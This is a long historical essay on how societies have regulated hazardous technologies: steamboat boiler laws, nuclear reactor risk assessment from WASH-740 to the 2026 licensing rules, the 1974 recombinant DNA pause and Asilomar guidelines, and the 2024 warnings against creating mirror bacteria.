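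The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, turned some of these ideas into guidelines around 2000. The guidelines require that artificial replicators be unable to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and they discourage designs that can evolve. They give careful developers a clear standard, but compliance is voluntary.

Neither the limits on replicators nor the guidelines deal with ordinary weapons, which Phoenix and Drexler considered a bigger problem. A factory that can make cheap computers might also make cheap missiles or drones, and governments would have good reasons to want them. Preventing an arms race in these weapons would again require agreements between states.

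The machines are still a long way off, as Rintamaki's review showed, but governments regulate another kind of nanotechnology. Since 2020, for example, the European Union has required companies to provide specific safety information when they register chemicals in the form of very small particles. Those rules cover what happens when people breathe in or swallow the particles, or when the particles get into the environment, but not machines that copy themselves.

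## Safety rules from real and imagined accidents: boilers and reactors

Nobody has ever seen a replicator escape, so Drexler had to imagine how it might happen. Steam boilers in nineteenth-century America exploded so often that engineers could study the wreckage, and Congress could see that its first safety law had failed. A century later, nuclear regulators could not risk repeated disasters in order to learn from them, so they wrote rules for accidents they had only imagined.

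### Why steamboats exploded

A steamboat on the Mississippi or its tributaries carried up to seven boilers, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch wrought iron. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain why most explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during stops because raising steam again took time. But the main drive shaft powered the boilers' water pump, so the pump stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated metal that water no longer covered, weakening it until it burst.

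The boilers were strong enough when they had water in them. Steam at pressure *p* pulls apart the wall of a cylinder of diameter *d* and thickness *t* with a stress of:

p × d / (2t)

At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the boiler's shell is 110 × 42 / 0.5, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Sound wrought iron could take roughly 50,000, though a riveted seam was weaker. The design margin therefore allowed for a good deal of excess pressure, but not for an empty boiler, whose iron could get red-hot and lose most of its strength.

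Engineers knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous but not why. Some believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary to investigate. He paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

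Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry. They found no hydrogen, and they showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. They also found that the more water they injected into a very hot boiler, the further the pressure fell, which contradicted another popular theory, that the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler.

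Few of the people running steamboats heard about this. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in his own report, which had a printing of 10,000.

### A weak law and a stronger one

States began requiring inspections in 1826, starting with Alabama. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective, because each applied only to travel within one state. Congress passed its own law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people.

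The U.S. Congress barred anyone with a financial interest in making steam engines from inspecting them. But it let the boat owner pay the inspector $5 per inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the job. It also gave no criteria for what counted as a safe boiler. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

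In 1852 Congress tried again, creating a federal Steamboat Inspection Service that licensed engineers and pilots, paid the inspectors, and could order changes to a boat at any time. Each year inspectors had to test the boilers by filling them with water at one and a half times their working pressure. The working pressure itself could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Cold water stores little energy, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. Every boat also needed a way to supply its boilers with enough water, and a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. Congress forbade officials to issue papers to a passenger steamboat that did not comply.

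Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions with estimates of how far people travelled. The table gives averages of their yearly rates for the western rivers.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before federal law | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 2.3 | 28 |

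The first law seems to have contributed little to the first improvement. The rate was already falling before 1838, and Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant separate effect of that law.

The 1852 law had a clear effect. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been more than four times as many explosions in 1853 as there were. Over the eight years to 1860, the actual total was about 60% below the trend. But the gap narrowed over time, and by 1860 the trend predicted only 1.7 times the actual rate. On the same trend, boats would have reached the actual 1853 rate by about 1864 without the law. The law therefore probably brought the improvement forward by about a decade, during which people travelled billions of miles by steamboat.

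Several better devices spread in the years just before 1852. The most important may have been the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped. Glass gauges let the crew see the water level, and wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron at the ends of the boilers. These devices could account for some of the law's apparent effect. Langlois and colleagues looked for a similar drop starting in 1848 or 1850 and found none. The law also required adequate feed water and gauges, so it worked partly by making owners who had been slow to buy such equipment catch up with more careful ones.

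They nevertheless suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than federal inspection. Their figures give little direct support for this, since the rate did not drop suddenly after the 10,000 copies appeared in 1849. Better understanding could have contributed to the steady improvement, but so could better workmanship or the trend towards boats with fewer owners, who had more reason to supervise their crews.

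Regulators could also choose the wrong device. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how steamboat engineers revolted against a patented "safety guard" that the Treasury Department introduced under the 1852 law.

Some accounts exaggerate the crisis that led to the law. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, reports seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the preceding eight months. Rates calculated by Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the higher figure probably includes other waters or other kinds of accident. By their estimate, the risk of dying in a boiler explosion, per mile travelled, was similar to the risk of dying in a car for most of the twentieth century, but Congress acted because it saw so many people die at once.

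### Inspectors with money at stake

The 1852 law did not prevent the worst steamboat disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded with Union soldiers returning from prison camps, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people. Design World attributes the disaster to a lack of uniform boiler standards. This is an overstatement for passenger steamboats, because the law already limited their boiler pressure and required iron stamped with its quality. The criticism is fair for boilers in mills and factories, which federal law did not cover.

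Private insurers began to fill this gap in 1866, when the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut. It inspected every boiler it insured and paid for the damage if one exploded, so its inspectors saved the company money whenever they found a cracked plate in time. An inspector under the 1838 law, by contrast, earned his $5 whether or not he looked carefully, and he might lose the owner's business by refusing a certificate.

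Insurers can set a sensible premium only if they know roughly how often accidents happen, and boilers supplied plenty of evidence. History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology* reports more than 1,200 explosions in the United States between 1880 and 1890. Many more boilers were in use then than in the steamboat era, so the total is a poor measure of how safe a typical boiler was, but inspectors had hundreds of failures to learn from.

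In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state responded with detailed rules for building boilers. Manufacturers did not want to build a different boiler for every state, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to write a common code. The first edition, dated 1914 and issued in 1915, specified which materials to use, how to join them and how thick to make the walls. In general, a new boiler had to be about five times as strong as its working pressure required. The society had no power to enforce the code, so states and cities made it law.

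The number of lives the code saved is much harder to estimate than the effect of the 1852 law, because by the time of the code, steel had replaced wrought iron and many factories had switched to designs that kept the water in narrow tubes, where a single failure released less energy. But the code did make such improvements compulsory for makers who would otherwise have left them out to save money.

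### Reactors without an accident record

Early reactor engineers had no wreckage to study. McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, pointed out in the 1950s that reactors had caused essentially no serious accidents, so there were no statistics of the kind insurance companies use. (The third author was the same Edward Teller who had asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air.)

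The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, dealt with this by choosing accidents in advance. For each of these design-basis accidents, the designer assumes a serious failure, such as a sudden break in a large cooling pipe, and has to show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the plant's safety systems would protect the public. The plant also needs several barriers between the fuel and the outside world, so that one can hold if another fails, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

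This approach does not require knowing how likely the accident is, but it may leave the plant unprepared for accidents that nobody listed.

Congress also wanted to know how bad an accident could be if the safety systems failed. Private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover an unlimited loss whose likelihood they could not estimate. While Congress considered a bill to solve this problem, the AEC had Brookhaven National Laboratory study the worst case. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually known as WASH-740, considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. If the reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage.

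The Price-Anderson Act became law the same year. It limited the industry's liability for one accident to $560 million, of which private insurers would cover $60 million and the government the rest. The damage in the worst case was more than twelve times the limit. Boiler insurers had given owners a financial reason to prevent explosions, but the cap left reactor owners with little such reason to prevent the very worst accidents. The public had to rely mainly on licensing and inspection for protection against them.

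The AEC asked experts for their opinions and called the probability of the worst case "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. As a rule of thumb, *N* reactor-years without an accident show with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance per reactor is below about 3/*N*, so confirming the estimate from experience would have taken about three million accident-free reactor-years. Even by the mid-1970s, Americans had only about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation, which could rule out only rates above about 1 in 70.

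In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) describes the AEC's attempt to do better. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update of WASH-740. The estimated consequences of an accident were worse this time because reactors had become larger. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts them at 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage.

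The AEC commissioned estimates of the probability of a major accident. One contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. If that limit were the true rate, a country with 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. Another method gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff thought the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update until a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue in 1973.

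The containment building proved a less reliable last defence than the AEC had assumed. In 1966 its advisers realised that in the new, larger reactors, molten fuel might melt through the steel vessel and then breach the containment. People jokingly called this the "China syndrome", after the idea that the fuel would melt all the way to China. If the cooling system failed, the containment could now fail too, so the two barriers were no longer independent.

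General Electric wanted to make the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. Clifford Beck, an adviser on the AEC's regulatory staff, answered that the company underestimated the value of independent defences that worked in different ways. The AEC kept its containment requirements but softened them, and it moved research money from the behaviour of molten fuel to tests of emergency cooling.

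### How an event tree works

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the likelihood and consequences of reactor accidents. About 60 people worked on the study, which cost around $4 million. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power plant.

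Rasmussen's team had no record of meltdowns, so they worked from records of pump, valve and pipe failures. They used an event tree to work out how these failures could combine into an accident. An event tree starts with one failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path.

Suppose a cooling pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each year. When it breaks, the emergency cooling and the containment each fail 1 time in 100. In this simplified example, the two fail independently.

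| Emergency cooling | Containment | Chance per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Holds | About 1 in 1,020 | The fuel stays solid |
| Works | Fails | About 1 in 101,000 | The fuel stays solid, so little escapes |
| Fails | Holds | About 1 in 101,000 | The fuel melts, but the building contains it |
| Fails | Fails | 1 in 10 million | The fuel melts and radioactivity escapes |

To find out how often the emergency cooling fails, the analyst uses a fault tree, which starts with the failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose there are two pumps, either of which is enough, and each independently fails to start 1 time in 20. Both fail 1 time in 400, or 0.25% of the time. If they also share a valve that sticks 0.75% of the time, the whole system fails about 1% of the time. Adding a third pump would hardly help, because the valve causes three quarters of the failures. A check valve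 was the largest single contributor to meltdown risk in one of the two reactor types Rasmussen's team studied.

Common-cause failure can make the answer from an event tree badly wrong. Suppose that 1 pipe break in 1,000 comes with something that disables both the cooling and the containment, such as an earthquake. The yearly chance of a release is then:

1/1,000 × (1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1.1 in a million

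This is about eleven times the original answer, even though the shared cause accompanies only one break in 1,000. The shared cause also changes where money should go. Making the emergency cooling ten times as reliable would cut the total risk by only 8%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would cut it by about 45%.

Reactor makers had already shown how badly an analyst could misjudge risk by ignoring shared causes of failure. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, argued that a reactor's emergency shutdown system might fail about once in every 1,000 times it was needed, because one defect could disable all its duplicate parts. This had recently happened to the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. General Electric put the odds of an accident of this kind at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the estimate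 "nonsense".

### What the study found and how sure it could be

AEC leaders had expected Rasmussen to confirm that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million. His final estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, 50 times higher. With 100 reactors, the United States could expect a meltdown about once in 200 years.

More reassuringly, the study found that most meltdowns would kill nobody. It estimated the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards at 1 in 3 million per reactor per year. The worst accident it considered would kill 3,300 people and had about a 1 in a billion chance of happening.

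The most useful finding for regulators was that the main dangers were small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures, rather than the large pipe breaks that designers had been told to prepare for.

The executive summary gave the most prominence to comparisons with other risks. It claimed, for example, that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people, but this counted only people who died soon after the accident. Elsewhere the summary estimated that an accident with odds of one in a million would cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years.

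The summary gave the uncertainty in its probabilities as a factor of about five in either direction. After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to check the work. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the method was sound but that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low.

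The study exaggerated the danger in some ways, for example by giving operators no credit for improvising, as they had done in 1975 when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned the control cables of several safety systems. It understated the danger in other ways, because the team had too little data on many parts, treated common-cause failures poorly and had not shown convincingly that fires and earthquakes added little risk. Lewis and colleagues also complained that the calculations were almost impossible to follow, which had made it hard for outsiders to find mistakes.

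They pointed out that no one can prove an event tree complete, a weakness that Ord and colleagues later expressed as a formula. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

Defenders of the study thought it had been too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work for the electric power industry, argued that the study's average estimates were most likely 12 times too high. But it also concluded that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, which supported Lewis's main point.

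In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still told its staff to use the method more widely, mainly to compare accidents and designs. The distinction was sensible because an error that makes every estimate three times too high does not change which accident is most likely.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

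Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. A reading on another instrument made them think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started correctly. About half the reactor's fuel melted. The containment held, and people nearby received very little radiation.

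The accident confirmed two of the study's most important findings. It began with a small leak and a human error, and like most of the meltdowns in the study, it did little direct harm to the public. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC gave too little attention to small leaks and human error in its research and rules. According to Wellock, the NRC began to apply the study's insights after the accident.

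Three Mile Island also exposed a gap in the study, which had treated operator errors mainly as failures to carry out a required step. The operators in Pennsylvania made a worse error when they misunderstood what was happening and turned down a system that was working. To include that branch in the tree, an analyst would have had to imagine that the instruments could mislead the operators.

After the accident, the overall estimate looked somewhat optimistic. Large commercial reactors in the United States had run for only about 300 reactor-years by 1978. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 1.5%, or 7% at the pessimistic end of the study's range. But a single accident is weak evidence. The comparison is also rough, because the study assumed that molten fuel would eventually get through the floor of the building, and at Three Mile Island it stayed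 inside the reactor vessel.

The NRC later updated the estimates in a study of five plants, and in 1989 it set up a special committee to provide outside review of the draft. Lewis had found the outside review of the earlier estimates inadequate.

The disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011 was a common-cause failure on a much larger scale. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. A tsunami roughly 14 metres high then flooded the site, which its owner had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 metres. The water disabled emergency generators and electrical panels together, and three reactors melted down.

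Fukushima also showed the limits of estimating each reactor's risk separately. Multiplying the risk of one reactor by the number of reactors gives the average number of meltdowns, but not the chance that several happen at once and the same exhausted staff have to deal with all of them.

The NRC ordered American plants to prepare for accidents worse than those they were designed to withstand, and its *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the orders into a general rule. Plants now keep portable pumps and generators that workers can connect if the built-in ones fail. Nobody has to predict the cause of the failure, because a portable pump can cool the fuel after a flood, a fire or something no analyst thought of, as long as it is stored where the same event cannot destroy it.

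### Licensing reactors in 2025 and 2026

For decades, American reactors had to meet detailed requirements written for designs cooled by ordinary water. In the mid-2000s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began exploring ways to build risk assessment into these regulations but made no formal change, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The NRC finished them in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026).

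Risk analysis is central to an application under the new rules, known as Part 53. eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* says every plant needs a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two. In return, the NRC gives developers more freedom in how they design and run the plant. Part 53 is voluntary, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), so developers can still apply under the older rules.

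This is a reasonable way to treat a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt, for which the old list of pipe breaks may make little sense. But such designs have a short accident record, as all reactors did in 1957. *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* says that probabilities are always unavailable for future technologies whose basic structure is new. That is slightly too pessimistic for a reactor, since many of its pumps and valves will be familiar, but it describes the problem well for new fuels and coolants, and for any failure that nobody has yet seen in them.

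The government is trying to speed up licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it issued a rule that lets companies support their applications with earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews and that applicants must meet the same safety requirements.

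It may not have the people to do so. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. A risk assessment needs expert reviewers even more than a list of fixed requirements does, because it is much harder to notice that an assessment has left out a possible accident sequence than that a plant lacks a required pump.

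In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman supports it, and the committee will still review safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". That description would have covered the China syndrome, which the committee debated in the 1960s, and the shutdown failures that its consultant Epler warned about. But the committee will no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research, and it will lose its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days.

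## Pausing research: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Nuclear regulators wrote rules for hypothetical accidents while companies kept building reactors. In 1974, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. In 2024, another group analyzed the dangers of mirror bacteria and warned against creating them, at least a decade before anyone would be able to.

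### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species in a test tube and put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that had lived in laboratories for decades. It was perhaps the best-understood species in the world, according to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, asked him what would happen if the bacteria got out and settled in people's intestines. Berg could not show that they wouldn't spread cancer, so he put off the experiment.

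The National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to look into the dangers of this kind of work, which biologists called recombinant DNA research. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards". One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They also urged caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria, but most other work could continue.

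The eleven signatories admitted that they had little data and were worried about a possible danger, not a demonstrated one. Several stood to lose experiments of their own, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method that made the work possible.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause, which it describes as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The pause was easier to maintain because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on the same funders and journals.

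### The Asilomar meeting

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. The scientists knew little more about the hazards than Berg's group had the previous summer, and they disagreed about how serious the hazards were.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued that researchers should supplement laboratory walls by breeding bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. This made agreement easier, because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree that a weaker bacterium would be safer. The lawyers pointed out that anyone who caught an infection from a laboratory could sue, which seems to have made some participants more willing to accept rules.

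On the last day, the participants voted almost unanimously to resume most of the work under restrictions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments by their estimated risk and recommended stricter containment for riskier ones. It advised against a few entirely, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

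### Matching the laboratory to the bacterium

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory whose staff followed good practice. In a P2 laboratory, staff limited access and used safety cabinets for work that might release fine droplets. A P3 laboratory drew air inwards to keep germs from drifting out. P4 added airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers and treatment of all waste.

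There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant the usual research strain, *E. coli* K-12, which was already poorly suited to the human gut after decades in the laboratory. An EK2 strain had further defects, so that no more than 1 cell in 100 million could perpetuate the foreign DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals, including people or other primates, to confirm an EK2 strain's weakness.

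The guidelines then paired the two scales. For experiments that copied random pieces of a species' DNA, some of the requirements were:

| Source of the DNA | Minimum containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

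The rules were strictest for primate DNA because it seemed most likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. Researchers who used a better-tested bacterium could work in a less elaborate laboratory.

A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre. If someone spills a tenth of a millilitre, about 100 million cells escape, and with an EK2 strain only about one of them could maintain the foreign DNA. A spill of ten litres would leave about 100,000 such cells. This helps explain why the guidelines forbade cultures larger than about ten litres when the DNA was known to make something harmful.

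The walls and the bacterium's defects worked in different ways, so an accident that defeated one would usually leave the other intact. Carelessness could defeat both, for example if someone grew the wrong strain and then spilled it.

### A bacterium designed to die

Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, set out to make an EK2 strain. He named it χ1776 in honour of the American bicentenary.

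Curtiss first disabled the bacterium's ability to make diaminopimelic acid, which *E. coli* needs for its cell wall and which human tissues do not supply. In the laboratory, he added the acid to the bacteria's food. Without it, a growing cell would outgrow its wall and burst.

Some early versions survived anyway because the bacteria coated themselves in a sticky sugar that held them together, so Curtiss had to disable that ability too. He also made the strain dependent on a supply of one ingredient of DNA, and sensitive to ultraviolet light and to bile, which would kill it in the gut.

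Curtiss combined several defects because bacteria can lose a defect by mutating. If two unrelated defects each reversed in 1 cell in 10 million, both would reverse in only 1 cell in 100 trillion. He also removed whole stretches of DNA, which a single mutation could not restore.

The NIH certified χ1776 in December 1976. Its safeguard was a real counterpart of the artificial "vitamin" that Drexler later proposed for replicators, and the sticky coat shows how such a safeguard can fail for a reason its designer has not considered. Curtiss could find and fix the problem because he could test his bacteria in small batches. Nobody can test replicators this way because they do not exist.

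χ1776 was so delicate that many researchers found it hard to work with. Some of them also resented waiting for approval. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before the NIH had certified it. The group destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one, but the public learned of the breach only months later.

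### Testing the fear on mice

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, designed an experiment that tried to cause the harm people feared. Neither the pause nor the guidelines had relied on such an experiment. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and infects mice at very low doses. Infected mice produce antibodies, so the researchers could detect even a mild infection. They put the virus's entire DNA into *E. coli* and tested whether the bacteria could infect mice with the virus. They did the work in a P4 laboratory because of the possible danger.

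Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the main results in March 1979. Mice that ate or were injected with living bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not become infected. The DNA could still infect mice when the researchers purified it from the bacteria and cut the viral part free. Some of the material containing two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end was also infectious, though far less so than the ordinary virus.

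The bacteria therefore spread polyoma much less effectively than the virus itself did. This was good evidence against the fear that had stopped Berg, especially since the researchers had picked a virus that ought to have made infection easy to detect. In *Nature* later that year, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned whether the experiments had covered all the risks. Their doubt was reasonable, because a test with one tumour virus could not show what would happen if someone gave bacteria a toxin gene or a new resistance to antibiotics.

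Other evidence suggested that the rules were too strict. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. A bacterium needs many traits to cause an epidemic, including the ability to settle in the body, resist its defences and pass to someone else, and K-12 lacked most of them. That same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA would rarely make a working protein in *E. coli*.

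The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, after which researchers could do most K-12 experiments at P1 using an ordinary EK1 strain. The agency kept stricter rules for more dangerous work, such as copying the genes for powerful toxins.

The NIH imposed controls early and loosened them as it learned more, which is close to what Parson recommends for poorly understood risks. The NIH could learn because researchers experimented in small steps. They could feed a few bacteria to a few mice in a sealed laboratory, where a bad result would have revealed a danger without causing a catastrophe.

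### What Asilomar left out

Critics objected that scientists who wanted to do the experiments had written the rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents, most of them not scientists, studied the subject. The board let the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

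Defenders of Asilomar could reply that few outsiders understood the techniques in 1974, and that the scientists had agreed to restrict their own work with journalists present. The Cambridge board's example suggests that outsiders could have taken part sooner without stopping the research, and that the experts' proposals were not unreasonably lax.

The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes off the agenda. Berg later defended the choice, saying that they had only a few days and that laboratory safety was the urgent problem. The narrow agenda probably helped them agree. But the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was setting up a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Berg's letter had asked scientists to put off much the same kind of work. A voluntary pause among university biologists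 could not stop a government from developing these weapons.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. The rules did hinder some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its attempt to copy the human insulin gene to a P4 laboratory in England, where contamination with rat DNA ruined the experiment. A rival team succeeded first by building an insulin gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines restricted less.

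Berg answered that nobody had known in 1974 that the danger was so small. His is the better argument, because the original pause lasted only seven months and most of the strictest rules were gone within four years. That was a modest burden to accept while checking whether a common gut bacterium could spread cancer. Keeping the strictest rules until 1978 is harder to justify, because the NIH could have paid for the mouse experiments earlier.

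In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. This time the agenda included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than trying to agree on a single statement. One entreaty opposed creating mirror life.

### A warning before the capability

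Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. The two forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Biologists call this property chirality, or handedness. Enzymes fit one form and often cannot act on the other. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot use it as food, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

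All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse everything at once, so existing life could not evolve into a mirror bacterium, and people would have to build one.

For years a few biologists hoped to make mirror cells. In 2019 the National Science Foundation gave $3 million for work towards synthetic ones, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The geneticist George Church told *Wired* in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. That was a natural assumption, since a germ whose molecules have the wrong handedness might seem unable to interact with ours.

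Church later changed his mind. He was one of 38 scientists who wrote *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a warning published in *Science* alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of the others had also wanted to make mirror cells, and most of the group at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger.

Their argument begins with the immune system, which recognises germs largely by the shape of their molecules. To produce antibodies, for example, immune cells usually have to cut up a germ's proteins and display the pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Small numbers of ordinary bacteria regularly get through tiny breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally destroys them. If it could not destroy mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed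 the host.

Most germs can infect only certain species because they depend on adaptations to those hosts. Adamala and colleagues suspect that a mirror bacterium could do without such adaptations if a host's defences against it were weak enough. The same bacterium might then infect people, farm animals and crops.

Outside the body, viruses kill huge numbers of ordinary bacteria, tiny predators eat them, and other microbes poison them with natural antibiotics. Most of these attacks also depend on handedness, so a mirror bacterium might survive in soil or water even if it grew slowly, and keep infecting new hosts from there. In the worst case the group considered, it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

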